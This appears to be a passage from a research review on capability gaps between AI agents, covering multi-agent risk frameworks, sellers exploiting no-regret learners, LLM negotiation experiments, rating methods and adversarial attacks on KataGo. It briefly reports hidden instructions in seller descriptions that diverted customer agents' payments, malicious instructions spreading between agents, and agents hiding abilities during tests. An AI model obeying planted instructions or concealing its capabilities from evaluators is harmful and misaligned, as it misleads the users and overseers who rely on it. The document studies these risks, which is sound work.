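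The heading also affects the remedies. Some of the controls Reid and colleagues suggest for deceptive bargaining are mainly useful against dishonesty. One would let agents prove a claim, such as having sufficient funds, without revealing their balance. Another would let them make enforceable promises. Neither would hinder the seller who refuses three times. A reputation system might warn other buyers, provided the seller can't return under a new identity. Human approval of large deals and a cancellation period help the weaker side only if its principal recognises a bad deal. A marketplace could forbid the practice in its standards of conduct, but it would have to distinguish hard bargaining from exploitation.

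Reid and colleagues recommend a more suitable control under a different heading. They advise testing an agent intended for open environments against a capable and hostile counterpart, because an organisation can't establish beforehand what the agents it meets can do. One demonstration shows that an agent has an ability, but a failed test doesn't prove that it lacks one, especially if it has an incentive to hide it. An organisation that follows this advice doesn't need to measure the capability gap, because it assumes that the other side may be much stronger and checks how its own agent copes.

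Reid and colleagues also link the asymmetry factor to "cascading infection", in which malicious instructions spread from agent to agent, but they don't explain the connection. The reason may be that weaker agents are worse at telling an instruction from ordinary data. But the tests by Shapira and colleagues showed that using strong models doesn't guarantee safety.

### One owner, unequal agents

The asymmetry factor doesn't appear in the first tier. This makes sense if the concern is strategic advantage, because agents with the same owner usually have little reason to exploit one another. But unequal agents can still fail as a team. The simulated software team, for example, failed once it had a weak engineer, even though it kept producing code.

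One of the framework's recommendations might create capability gaps. Reid and colleagues advise companies to consider running their agents on different models, because copies of the same model share blind spots. They cite an evaluation of over 350 language models in which, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A company that follows this advice may have to replace some copies of its best model with weaker models. The change is worthwhile only if the new models catch more errors than they add, which probably depends on the jobs they are given.

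### Open environments

Reid and colleagues say these asymmetries go from governable to unverifiable in the third tier. No one can require agents to disclose anything, and what they do disclose is hard to check. The framework lists "counterparty opacity" as a separate risk factor, meaning that an agent doesn't know a stranger's incentives, abilities or likely behaviour in advance. As a result, an agent can't tell whether a stranger that gives it wrong information is incompetent or hostile. Reid and colleagues recommend trusting no one by default, which protects the agent but makes honest, less capable strangers harder to work with.

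The framework's most far-reaching example of a capability gap comes under "substrate capture", a failure in which some agents gain lasting influence over the systems that all of them use, such as marketplaces and reputation scores. The main example is a loop in which more capable agents earn more money, buy more computing power with it and become more capable still. The table of risk factors for open environments links substrate capture to conditions such as agents that stay active for a long time and infrastructure that changes in response to what agents do, but not to capability asymmetry. The two parts are consistent, because Reid and colleagues carry all the earlier risk factors forward as context. But someone who looked up the asymmetry factor would find bargaining and infection, and could miss the loop.

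Detecting such a concentration of capability requires observing the whole population of agents. A marketplace operator could map which agents influence which others and look for clusters. No operator can do this on the open internet, and Reid and colleagues list it as an unsolved problem.

Some sources of capability have their own headings. The speed difference between agents and their human overseers appears as "agent throughput exceeding human review". The number of copies matters in Sybil attacks, where one party poses as many independent ones. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, an average of nearly 90 each. Running 90 agents becomes an attack if they pose as unrelated customers and vouch for one another.

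The framework doesn't focus on dealings between agents and humans. Reid and colleagues discuss human overseers who can't keep up, but they defer the study of workplaces where people and agents delegate tasks to each other. Their scope also largely excludes customers who haggle directly with a company's agent.

### Knowledge, status and access to computing

Huang and colleagues put 12 of their 15 risks into three categories. In the first, agents exploit incentives, for example by keeping prices high without an explicit agreement. In the second, a group of agents reaches a conclusion for the wrong reasons. In the third, a system can't adapt when instructions are unclear or circumstances change. The other three risks, which include hidden messages, fit none of these categories.

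No risk on the list has unequal ability as its defining feature. The closest is the exploitation of privileged knowledge, which was tested in the experiment with the better-informed supplier. "Authority deference bias", in which agents give too much weight to a designated leader, also comes close. In the experiments, agents abandoned plans that met the required standards to follow the leader's preference.

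The designated leader's status doesn't imply ability, since it may be a weak agent. Deferring to the leader may be a sensible shortcut when it is the most capable member, so the bias probably does most harm when the leader is less capable than the agents that defer to it. An experiment could test this by making the strongest agent the leader in half the runs and the weakest agent the leader in the other half.

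The most knowledgeable agents can also be at a disadvantage. Huang and colleagues found that a majority could override a minority of experts over repeated rounds of discussion, even when the moderator initially opposed the majority's view. As in the teams that Pappu and colleagues studied, the group had the expertise it needed but failed to use it.

A fourth risk, "priority monopolization", suggests how a capability gap might arise. Agents competed for a limited supply of cheap computing time and could pay a fee to influence the queue order. Some agents fast-tracked each other while the rest were delayed. Huang and colleagues treat this as unfair access, but if the agents also needed that computing time for their own reasoning, those at the front of the queue would become more capable.

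Huang and colleagues warn that increasing capability can worsen both exploitation and overconfident agreement, but their warning is about the level of capability rather than capability gaps.

### How experts rated multi-agent risks

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025. Its 24 categories came from the AI Risk Repository, an MIT project that combines 74 earlier frameworks.

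The survey's definition of multi-agent risks closely resembles the taxonomy of Hammond and colleagues. It covers conflict and collusion that result from incentives. It also covers cascading failures, selection pressures, new security weaknesses and a lack of shared information and trust, which result from a system's structure. It doesn't mention unequal ability.

Of the 272 experts, 109 reported expertise in multi-agent risks, compared with 84 for cyberattacks and weapons. But multi-agent risks were not among the five categories rated most severe, or the five that experts most often picked as a top concern. On average, the experts still gave each of the 24 categories, including multi-agent risks, at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or over $100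 billion in losses. These probabilities may be too high, since Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

Capability gaps fit more clearly in another category, "power centralization", which covers the concentration of power and resources among those who own or have access to powerful AI. It was among the five most severe risks. Experts gave it an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe if no further precautions were taken, and 23.5% of them named it among their top three concerns, the second-highest share. If large companies' agents routinely outmaneuvered their customers' agents, the result could count as either a multi-agent risk or power centralization. The repository assigns each risk to the single best-fitting category, so worries about unequal agents may have raised the rating for power centralization instead.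 The survey therefore doesn't show how much experts worry about capability gaps between agents.

The experts' written comments show that some had such gaps in mind, although the definition didn't prompt them. One expert feared that agents would coordinate and exploit weaknesses faster than humans could intervene. Another raised education's vulnerability rating from "minimally" to "highly", partly because schools and universities differ so much in technical maturity and resources. A third considered multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk in their own right. If others agreed, this might also help explain why the category missed the top five.

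The survey covered differences in ability between people and organisations only indirectly. Experts rated how responsible each kind of actor was for addressing a risk, considering its obligations, its skills and resources, and its part in causing the harm. They generally gave the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and regulators, and rated users and the affected public as most vulnerable. Because the responsibility rating was a single score, it doesn't show which actors are unable to protect themselves.

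### From categories to tests

The review by Li and colleagues suggests that developers could overlook capability gaps in testing too. Their multi-agent category includes collusion, cascading failures, leaks of sensitive information, harmful group behaviour and coordination failures. Developers could test for each of these without pairing a strong agent with a weak one.

Even a gap in how safely two agents behave may be hard to establish. Li and colleagues ranked twelve models on each of four safety tests, none from the multi-agent category, and compared the rankings. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings), which is no better than chance. An agent that looks safer than its counterpart on one test may therefore look less safe on another.

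### Agents with complementary skills

Differences between agents can be dangerous even if no agent exploits another. *Distributional AGI Safety*, which Nenad Tomašev and colleagues published in December 2025, considers the possibility that general intelligence will first appear in a network of agents with complementary skills rather than in a single agent. One agent might be good at finding weaknesses in software, another at writing code and a third at persuading people. Reid and colleagues cite a related warning from Tomašev and co-authors that specialised agents could together become dangerously capable without any one of them crossing a risk threshold. As with emergent agency, the most important capability gap is between the group and those it deals with.

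The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, also covers people's ability to keep up with AI agents. In Reid and colleagues' summary, agent failures pose distinctive risks because humans have fewer opportunities to intervene, and interactions between agents add further risks.

### Why predictable exploitation is easy to leave out

Darius and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS study only risks that are both systemic and emergent. A systemic risk could harm a large part of society. An emergent risk arises from the interaction of a system's parts and can't be explained by how each part behaves alone. They examine two scenarios in detail. In one, AI agents trade and manage electricity on a smart grid, and may all follow the same strategy or keep prices high without agreeing to. In the other, agents that handle social welfare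 end up implicitly scoring citizens.

Darius and colleagues regard Hammond and colleagues' taxonomy as the closest to their own work, and generalise many of its risks. They also consider an unusually wide range of agents, from heating controllers that follow fixed rules to people and organisations that may act irrationally. These agents differ greatly in what they can do, but the paper distinguishes them by kind rather than by level of capability. A simple controller may do its one job more reliably than a far more capable agent.

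Darius and colleagues study only systemic risks, which excludes a single bad deal but not necessarily the combined effect of many, because they include slow erosion as well as sudden collapse. If better-equipped sellers' agents cost a million households $200 a year each, the households would lose $200 million annually without any single event an investigator could point to.

The requirement that a risk be emergent is a bigger obstacle. If tests show that one agent is much better at bargaining than another, nobody will be surprised when it gets the better deal. Huang and colleagues similarly define emergent multi-agent risks as failures that can't be predicted from any agent in isolation, and Hammond and colleagues limit their scope in much the same way. These definitions help separate multi-agent safety from the study of individual systems, but they also draw attention away from predictable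 failures.

Even when exploitation by a stronger agent is predictable, it still depends on interaction. Suppose an agent scores 50 on a bargaining test. It may get fair deals from other agents that score 50 and very poor ones from an agent that scores 90. Its own score would be the same in both cases, and its owner couldn't learn from testing it alone which kind of agent it will meet.

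## How stronger agents profit from weaker ones in bargaining and markets

An agent that plans ahead can exploit one that only learns from past results, and theorists have worked out how much the planner can gain. Experiments with language models measure more broadly how much better a stronger model does than a weaker one when the two bargain for real or imaginary goods.

### Selling to a buyer that learns from past results

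Suppose an agent bids thousands of times on the same kind of item, such as advertising space next to search results. A simple strategy is to keep a running total of what each possible bid would have earned so far and pick the bid with the highest total. Several standard learning algorithms are "mean-based", meaning they work roughly like this and almost never choose an option whose total is far behind another's.

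They are also "no-regret". Regret is how much more a learner would have earned by choosing the single best option every time. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. This guarantee is useful, but it compares the learner only with fixed choices, and a clever opponent can exploit that.

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) shows how a seller can profit from a buyer that uses a no-regret learning algorithm. In its main example, the buyer's value for an item is drawn at random each round and is 1/4 with probability 1/2, 1/2 with probability 1/4, or 1 with probability 1/4. A seller that charges 1/4 sells every time and earns 1/4 a round. Prices of 1/2 and 1 also earn an average of 1/4 a round, because the item then sells half the time and a quarter of the time, respectively. No fixed price earns more, although the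 item is worth ½ × ¼ + ¼ × ½ + ¼ × 1 = ½ to the buyer on average.

Now suppose the seller plans over 1,200 rounds. It gives the item away for the first 600 and charges 1 for the last 600. The buyer can accept or decline each time, and keeps a separate total for each of its three possible values. The timing works out as if the buyer had the same value in every round:

- If the value is 1, accepting never loses money, so the buyer always accepts.
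- If the value is 1/2, accepting gains 1/2 in each free round and loses 1/2 in each later one. The total stays above zero until the very end, so the buyer again accepts throughout.
- If the value is 1/4, the total reaches 150 in the free rounds and then falls by 3/4 a round. It runs out after 200 paid rounds, and the buyer declines from then on.

The seller therefore earns 1 in each of the first 200 paid rounds and an average of 1/2 in each of the remaining 400, for a total of 400, compared with 300 at the best fixed price. The buyer overpays because the free rounds still count in favour of accepting.

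To get close to the full 600, the seller offers several options with staggered schedules. Each option at first provides nothing, then provides the item free for a short time, and then costs 1 until the end. A new free period begins just as a buyer with the lowest value would have lost everything it gained from the previous option. The buyer therefore always has an option with a good record, and takes the item in nearly every round. With the right timing, a buyer with value *v* pays 1 in about a fraction *v* of the rounds and gets the item free in the others. On average it pays about what the item is worth to it, so it gains almost nothing.

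| Seller's method | Revenue over 1,200 rounds |
|---|---|
| Best fixed price | 300 |
| A cheaper option added later, with a buyer that never bids above its value | 350 |
| Free at first, then expensive | 400 |
| Many staggered options | Close to 600 |

The seller needs to know what kind of learner it faces, but it doesn't need to know how likely each value is, because one schedule works for all cases. The method also works when the buyer can see what it would have gained from every option, so the buyer's disadvantage comes mainly from how it uses its data.

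A buyer that refuses to bid above the item's value loses less but can still overpay. In the version that earns 350, the seller offers the item at 1/2 throughout and adds an offer at 1/4 after a third of the rounds. When the item is worth 1, the buyer keeps paying 1/2, because the total gain available from the cheaper offer catches up with that from the 1/2 offer only at the end.

The weaker side can protect itself without planning ahead. In the free-then-expensive scheme, a buyer with value 1/2 would have done better to act as it would have with value 1/4, and so stop buying 400 rounds earlier. Braverman and colleagues designed a learner that makes this comparison, and proved that a seller facing it can earn essentially no more than by charging the best fixed price. They also defended the simpler learner, pointing out that its overpayment looks foolish only to someone who knows the price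 schedule, since the buyer can't tell whether a run of high prices is the new norm or an anomaly.

Braverman and colleagues cite research finding that most advertisers on Bing bid in a way consistent with no-regret learning. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends Braverman and colleagues' main result to auctions with several mean-based buyers.

### Planners and learners in other games

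Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, asked how far this carries over to games in general. They found that under mild assumptions, a planner can get almost as much from any no-regret learner as it could by publicly committing to a strategy first. Against a mean-based learner it can sometimes get more, as in this game, where the planner's payoff comes first:

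| | Learner plays left | Learner plays middle | Learner plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Planner plays top** | 0, just above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Planner plays bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The planner wants the bottom-right outcome. But if it commits to playing bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is middle, and the planner loses 2. By committing, the planner can average at most 0.

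Against a mean-based learner, the planner can play top for the first half of the game and bottom for the second. The learner settles on left in the first half, but left's total payoff turns negative soon after the planner switches. Middle's total falls by 1 a round in the first half and takes the whole second half to recover. Right's total stays at zero throughout, so the learner switches to right and plays it almost until the end. The planner earns 2 a round in the second half, or an average of 1 a round over the whole game.

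Deng and colleagues also proved that this extra gain is impossible in constant-sum games and in games where the learner has only two options. It is also impossible against a learner with no "swap regret", meaning one that couldn't have done much better by switching to a different option every time it chose a particular one. The constant-sum result suggests that bargaining, where the parties' interests only partly conflict, leaves more room for this kind of exploitation than chess or matching pennies.

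Planners also face difficulties. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (2024) notes that no efficient method was known for finding the best plan against a mean-based learner in general games. A planner that has to discover a good strategy by playing may also need an impractical number of rounds. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives a game in which this number grows exponentially with the number of options against a mean-based learner, but much more slowly against a learner with no swap regret. A mean-based learner can therefore take longer to figure out, even though it is easier to exploit. According to *Playing against no-regret players* (2022), a planner facing two learners instead of one may not even get what a public commitment would earn.

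### Project Deal

Agents built on language models often negotiate for a few rounds rather than thousands, and they don't follow a known learning rule, so researchers need experiments to measure their gains. The most realistic so far is Project Deal, the market in which Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees. Anthropic ran it four times in parallel with the same people, goods and instructions. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. People carried out only the deals from one of the all-Opus runs.

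| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | About 2 more | 0.001 |
| Price of an item when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price of an item when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher | 0.378 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. The average price was about $20, so having the better model was worth 12–13% of the price to either the buyer or the seller.

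Some of the advantage came from the opening price. An Opus agent listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and competing buyers pushed it up to $65. In another run, a Haiku agent listed the same ruby at $40, and a buyer talked it down to $35. Choosing a good opening price is arguably part of bargaining skill, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the haggling that follows.

People with the weaker agent generally didn't notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a scale where 4 is fair to both sides, while people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. However, such a small sample could have missed a moderate preference, and a difference of a few dollars is easy to overlook.

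Random assignment makes it unlikely that better instructions explain the gap. Anthropic also compared people who had asked for aggressive bargaining with those who hadn't. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of this came from their higher asking prices, and aggressive buyers paid no less. Anthropic acknowledges that this is in some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's prompting strategies did affect results. Another weakness of the price estimates is that agents chose their own trading partners, so Opus may have found better opportunities rather than bargained harder.

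### Simulated consumer purchases

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate over cars, electronics and homes, with each model playing both buyer and seller against every other. Both sides saw the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which the researchers estimated using GPT-4o. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price.

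One study measured the cost of using a weak agent, with DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as the weak ones. It compared 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal. Against a strong seller, weak buyers paid 1–2% more than a strong buyer did. Against a strong buyer, weak sellers received 7–14% less than a strong seller did.

Percentages of the full price make these losses look small, because most of the price covers the seller's cost. One of the products was a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated cost of $21,596. Applying the average discounts to this car gives:

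| Buyer | Seller | Average discount | Buyer saves | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.11% | $1,649 | $3,750 |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.99% | $807 | $4,592 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.35% | $4,684 | $715 |

In this illustration, a weak agent costs the buyer about half of the saving and the seller about four-fifths of the profit.

The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. Changing the buyer's model against a GPT-3.5 seller moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points, while changing the seller's model against a GPT-3.5 buyer moved it by up to 14.9 points. One possible reason is that a published retail price protects weak buyers, but not weak sellers, from the worst deals. In Project Deal, which had no official prices, the buyer's and seller's models mattered about equally.

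DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-3.5 come from different companies and generations, so they differ in style as well as capability. A cleaner test compared six models from the Qwen2.5 family, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The larger models generally got better deals in both roles. Zhu and colleagues deliberately used the same basic, untuned prompts for every model, so more careful instructions might have narrowed the gap.

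OpenAI's o3 got the best prices in both roles but closed relatively few deals, and GPT-4.1 made the largest total profit.

Some of the weak models' losses also had little to do with the other side's skill. The smaller Qwen model exceeded its buyer's budget in about 12% of negotiations and sold below cost in about 8%. Buyers with large budgets often revealed them when asked, despite instructions to avoid this, and sellers then raised their prices towards the budget, sometimes above the retail price. Average discounts were nearly 9 percentage points smaller at the highest budgets than at the lowest. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since a buyer that can't afford the retail price can only buy at a discount. But the gap fits Schelling's point that a limit on what one can pay may be an advantage.

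### A market with many sellers

Customers' agents in a larger market also have to decide which offers to consider. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft, simulated up to 100 customers looking for restaurants or contractors among 300 businesses. The researchers compared markets run on different models and did not match strong models against weak ones, so the results show how models cope with the same conditions but not what a stronger model gains from a weaker one.

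In one test, a business added fake awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions to its description. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but the hidden instructions often diverted all payments to that business when customers used GPT-4o or either of two smaller models. Writing such a description takes little skill, so a weak agent may lose to opponents no more capable than itself.

Even capable models had weaknesses. All the models favoured the first offer they received, choosing it 60–100% of the time and rarely choosing the third. A seller with a fast agent could therefore beat better offers even if the customer used a leading model. Some newer models also did much worse with more search results. With 100 results instead of three, customers' total benefit in the restaurant market fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, but only by 4% with the older GPT-4o. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the small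 models that fell for the hidden instructions, still served restaurant customers better than GPT-4o when nobody was cheating.

### Stronger and weaker models from different companies

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) is the most direct test of capability tiers. It covers 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment, but only the buyer knew how much demand to expect. All the models received the same style of prompt, including the payoff formulas.

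Between two models from the same company, the stronger one did better. When the seller was GPT-5.2, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the gains from trade, while a buyer using the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. Swapping which tier bought and which sold changed the split by about 17 percentage points.

When models from different companies bargained, capability was a poor guide to which got more. Two copies of the same model also rarely split the gain equally. The buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. Copies are equally capable, so these splits must come from the buyer and seller roles and how each model tends to behave in them. The most capable Qwen model was the weakest seller against other companies' leading models, keeping only 27% of the gain.

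Settings other than the choice of model also had large effects. Each prompt stated how much each side would lose from delay, and these figures explained 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment's design produced. Banning conversation and allowing only numerical offers raised the GPT-5-mini buyer's share from 41.9% to 51.3% when it faced a copy of itself, a much larger change than the 2.7 points from replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5.2.

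Capability had a clearer effect on avoidable mistakes. The lowest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the top tier. Liang and Xu recommend automatically checking the profit before an agent signs, a simple calculation that could prevent some of the costliest errors without a better model.

Weaker models can also do well in one role and badly in the other. In *The Language of Bargaining* (2026), GPT-3.5 made almost nothing as a seller in English, while GPT-4o made a large gain, but GPT-3.5 did extremely well as a buyer. Both models' advantages shrank when they negotiated in Gujarati. Any role effect may depend on who names a price first. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) points out that posting the opening price may favour the seller through anchoring,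 the tendency of later offers to stay near the first number.

Training can help make up for a model's smaller size in negotiation. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained four versions of Google's Gemma 4 as sellers and tested them on the same 1,152 negotiations against two leading models. A 12-billion-parameter version matched two leading models that played the same role before training and outscored them afterward. With identical training settings, however, the largest version improved far more than the smallest.

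### How large the advantage is, and when it disappears

There is fairly consistent evidence that a stronger model gets better terms than a weaker one from the same family when both receive comparable instructions. This happened in tests of Claude, Qwen2.5 and GPT-5 models, even though the three studies used different goods and rules. A stronger model from one company is much less certain to get more than a weaker one from another, since differences in how models tend to bargain can outweigh differences in capability.

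The stronger agents' advantage was about an eighth of the price in Project Deal, between 1% and 14% of the price in the simulated purchases, and about 3 to 17 percentage points of the gain from trade in the supply contracts. The share of the gain is the better measure of harm, because a loss of 2% of the price can be a large part of what a buyer hoped to save.

These experiments may understate what a strong agent could gain from a long relationship. They mostly tested separate negotiations, whereas the planning seller needs many rounds with the same learner. None of them let a strong model plan over hundreds of deals with a weaker one that adjusted to its own results. Tabacof and Joglekar did find a hint that practice against a familiar opponent helps. When they trained their smallest seller more aggressively, most of its improvement came against the test buyer from the same model family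 as its training partners.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* describes a proposal to give agents credentials so that they deal only with others of similar capability. This might prevent some of the most lopsided deals within a model family. But when two identical Qwen agents bargained, the buyer got 70% of the gain on average, so a seller could do badly even against an equally capable opponent.

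## Measuring relative capability and exploitability

Matching agents of similar capability would require a way to compare them. Developers mostly publish benchmark scores, which measure how well each agent does on a fixed set of tasks. Suppose one agent scores 90 on arithmetic and 50 on reading, while another scores 70 on both. Their averages are the same, but the second will probably do better in a dispute over a long contract.

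Benchmarks with more relevant tasks would help, but their questions stay the same whoever answers them, while an opponent can adapt. For example, a seller can learn to refuse three times before agreeing to a price. Researchers therefore usually have to compare two agents by having them play each other.

### Elo ratings

The most common way to summarise such matches is the Elo system, devised for chess. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, a player's expected score is

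1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. Equal ratings give 0.5, and a lead of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 1/10), or about 0.91. After each game, both ratings move in proportion to how surprising the result was. With a typical setting, a favourite with a 400-point lead gains about 3 points for winning and loses about 29 for losing.

The formula assumes that every player's strength can be measured on a single scale. If A is rated 400 points above B, and B is rated 400 above C, then A has 10 to 1 odds against B, B has the same odds against C, and A has 100 to 1 odds against C. As long as the assumption holds, the formula can predict matches between players who have never met.

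Elo ratings can't predict the results between three agents that play rock, paper, scissors if one always plays rock, one always paper and one always scissors. Each agent wins every game against one opponent and loses every game against the other, so all three end up with the same rating. Elo then predicts a score of 0.5 in every pairing, but the true score is always 0 or 1. This relationship is intransitive, meaning that A beating B and B beating C doesn't imply that A beats C.

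Real programs can form cycles too. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, looked at results for two versions of AlphaGo, one using a "value network" and the other a "policy network", and an older program called Zen:

| Match | Elo's prediction for the first player | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 0.41 | 0.7 |
| Policy version against Zen | 0.67 | 1.0 |
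| Zen against value version | 0.42 | 0.6 |

Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. Balduzzi and colleagues also tried an extended rating that gives each program extra numbers to represent its style of play, which identified all three favourites correctly.

### Near-copies and Nash averaging

A rating also depends on who else is in the pool. Suppose A beats B 99% of the time, B beats C 99% of the time, and C beats A 99% of the time. All three have equal ratings. Adding an exact copy of C gives B another opponent it nearly always beats and A another it nearly always loses to. If every pair plays equally often, B's Elo rating ends up about 180 points above A's. Those ratings predict that B beats A 74% of the time, although A still wins 99% of their games.

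This is a practical problem for AI agents because most commercial agents run on a few model families, so a test pool could easily contain many near-copies. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) raises the same concern about the Elo-style leaderboards that rank chatbots.

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a remedy called Nash averaging, which is based on a game between two hypothetical managers. Each manager chooses an agent from the pool, or a random mix of agents, and tries to beat the other's choice. In equilibrium, each manager uses a mix that no other choice can beat on average. If several mixes qualify, the method takes the one that spreads its weight most evenly. Each agent's rating is its average performance against this mix.

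In the example with A, B and C, each agent has a weight of one-third in the mix. When a copy of C joins, C and its copy share C's third, and all ratings stay the same. If one agent beats all the others, it gets all the weight, and the others' ratings depend only on how they do against it.

The same idea works for benchmarks if one manager chooses agents and the other chooses the tasks that are hardest for them. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 players, one of them human, and 54 Atari video games. The human tied with the best programs of the time, which suggested that the programs had seemed superior partly because the selection of games suited them.

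A small difference in the results can sharply change the weights in Nash averaging, and the ratings will still be misleading if the pool lacks an important kind of opponent. Nash averaging also doesn't predict individual matches. A, B and C all get a rating of zero, which correctly indicates that none is best overall but doesn't indicate that A will almost certainly beat B.

The original method covers only two-player constant-sum games, which excludes most bargaining. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) extends it to mixed-motive games and to games with more than two players, and copies still can't distort the ratings.

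### Do cycles disappear among the best players?

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argued that in the games people like to play, cycles are, roughly speaking, mainly a problem among mediocre players. Elo ratings would then be more useful for advanced agents. The height of the spinning top represents overall strength, and its width represents how much strategies of similar strength beat one another in cycles. The top is widest in the middle and narrows towards perfect play. It also narrows at the bottom, because there are few ways to lose to everyone.

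Czarnecki and colleagues proved that the middle of the spinning top can be extremely wide. In many games, both players can make a number of moves while either can still win. Players can use these moves as a code to identify each other's strategies, then deliberately win or lose to complete any chosen pattern of results, including a cycle. Tic-tac-toe allows any pattern of results among 47 strategies, and Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Players trying to win would not play this way, but the researchers also found the spinning-top shape in data from nine games.

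### Exploitability

A rating describes how an agent does on average against some pool of opponents. Exploitability describes how it does against the worst possible opponent. In a two-player constant-sum game, a player's exploitability is

v − (the player's average payoff against a best response),

where v is the value of the game, meaning what the player could guarantee itself with optimal play. A best response is the strategy that does best against that particular player.

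In rock, paper, scissors with payoffs of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the value is zero:

| Strategy | Best response | Average payoff against it | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | Always paper | −1 | 1 |
| Rock half the time, paper and scissors a quarter each | Always paper | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Each a third of the time | Anything | 0 | 0 |

The first and third players each average zero against each other, so you couldn't tell from any number of their games that the first is as exploitable as possible. The third player, like the coin-tosser in matching pennies, can't be exploited at all but never comes out ahead on average.

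This definition of exploitability doesn't carry over neatly to bargaining. A mixed-motive game has no single value to compare the agent's result with, and the opponent's best response maximizes its own gain, which may not hurt the agent most. An evaluator has to choose another standard, such as the deal that two equally capable agents would have reached.

### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak one

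A very strong system can still be very easy to exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary by having it repeatedly play frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weaker versions and progressing to stronger ones. The adversary learned only from its own moves. It could use KataGo's neural network to evaluate any position, but it had no access to the network's parameters.

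The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked 99.9% of the time when KataGo chose its moves without searching ahead. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo.

Wang and colleagues then blocked this trick and trained another adversary, with 14% as much compute as was used to train KataGo. This adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it. It won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. Even at ten million steps, which would take over an hour per move on high-end home computers, the adversary won 72% of 50 games. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

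Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, so no set of Elo ratings can fit these results. KataGo lost 97% of its games against the adversary, for an average payoff of −0.94 if a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. If the players take each colour equally often, so that the value of the game is zero, KataGo's exploitability was at least 0.94, almost as high as that of someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors.

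The cycle also fits poorly with the spinning-top account. In the simplest version of that account, strategies come in layers, and each strategy beats every strategy in the layers below. Cycles can then occur only within a layer, which would put KataGo in the same layer as amateurs. KataGo may be much further from perfect play than its results against humans suggest.

People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and won over 90% of online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. The expert also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, the extra stones a weaker player normally receives at the start.

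### Defences that stop only known attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with such rings. By the following May, the original adversary lost all 50 games against KataGo, which used only 32 search steps. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 steps.

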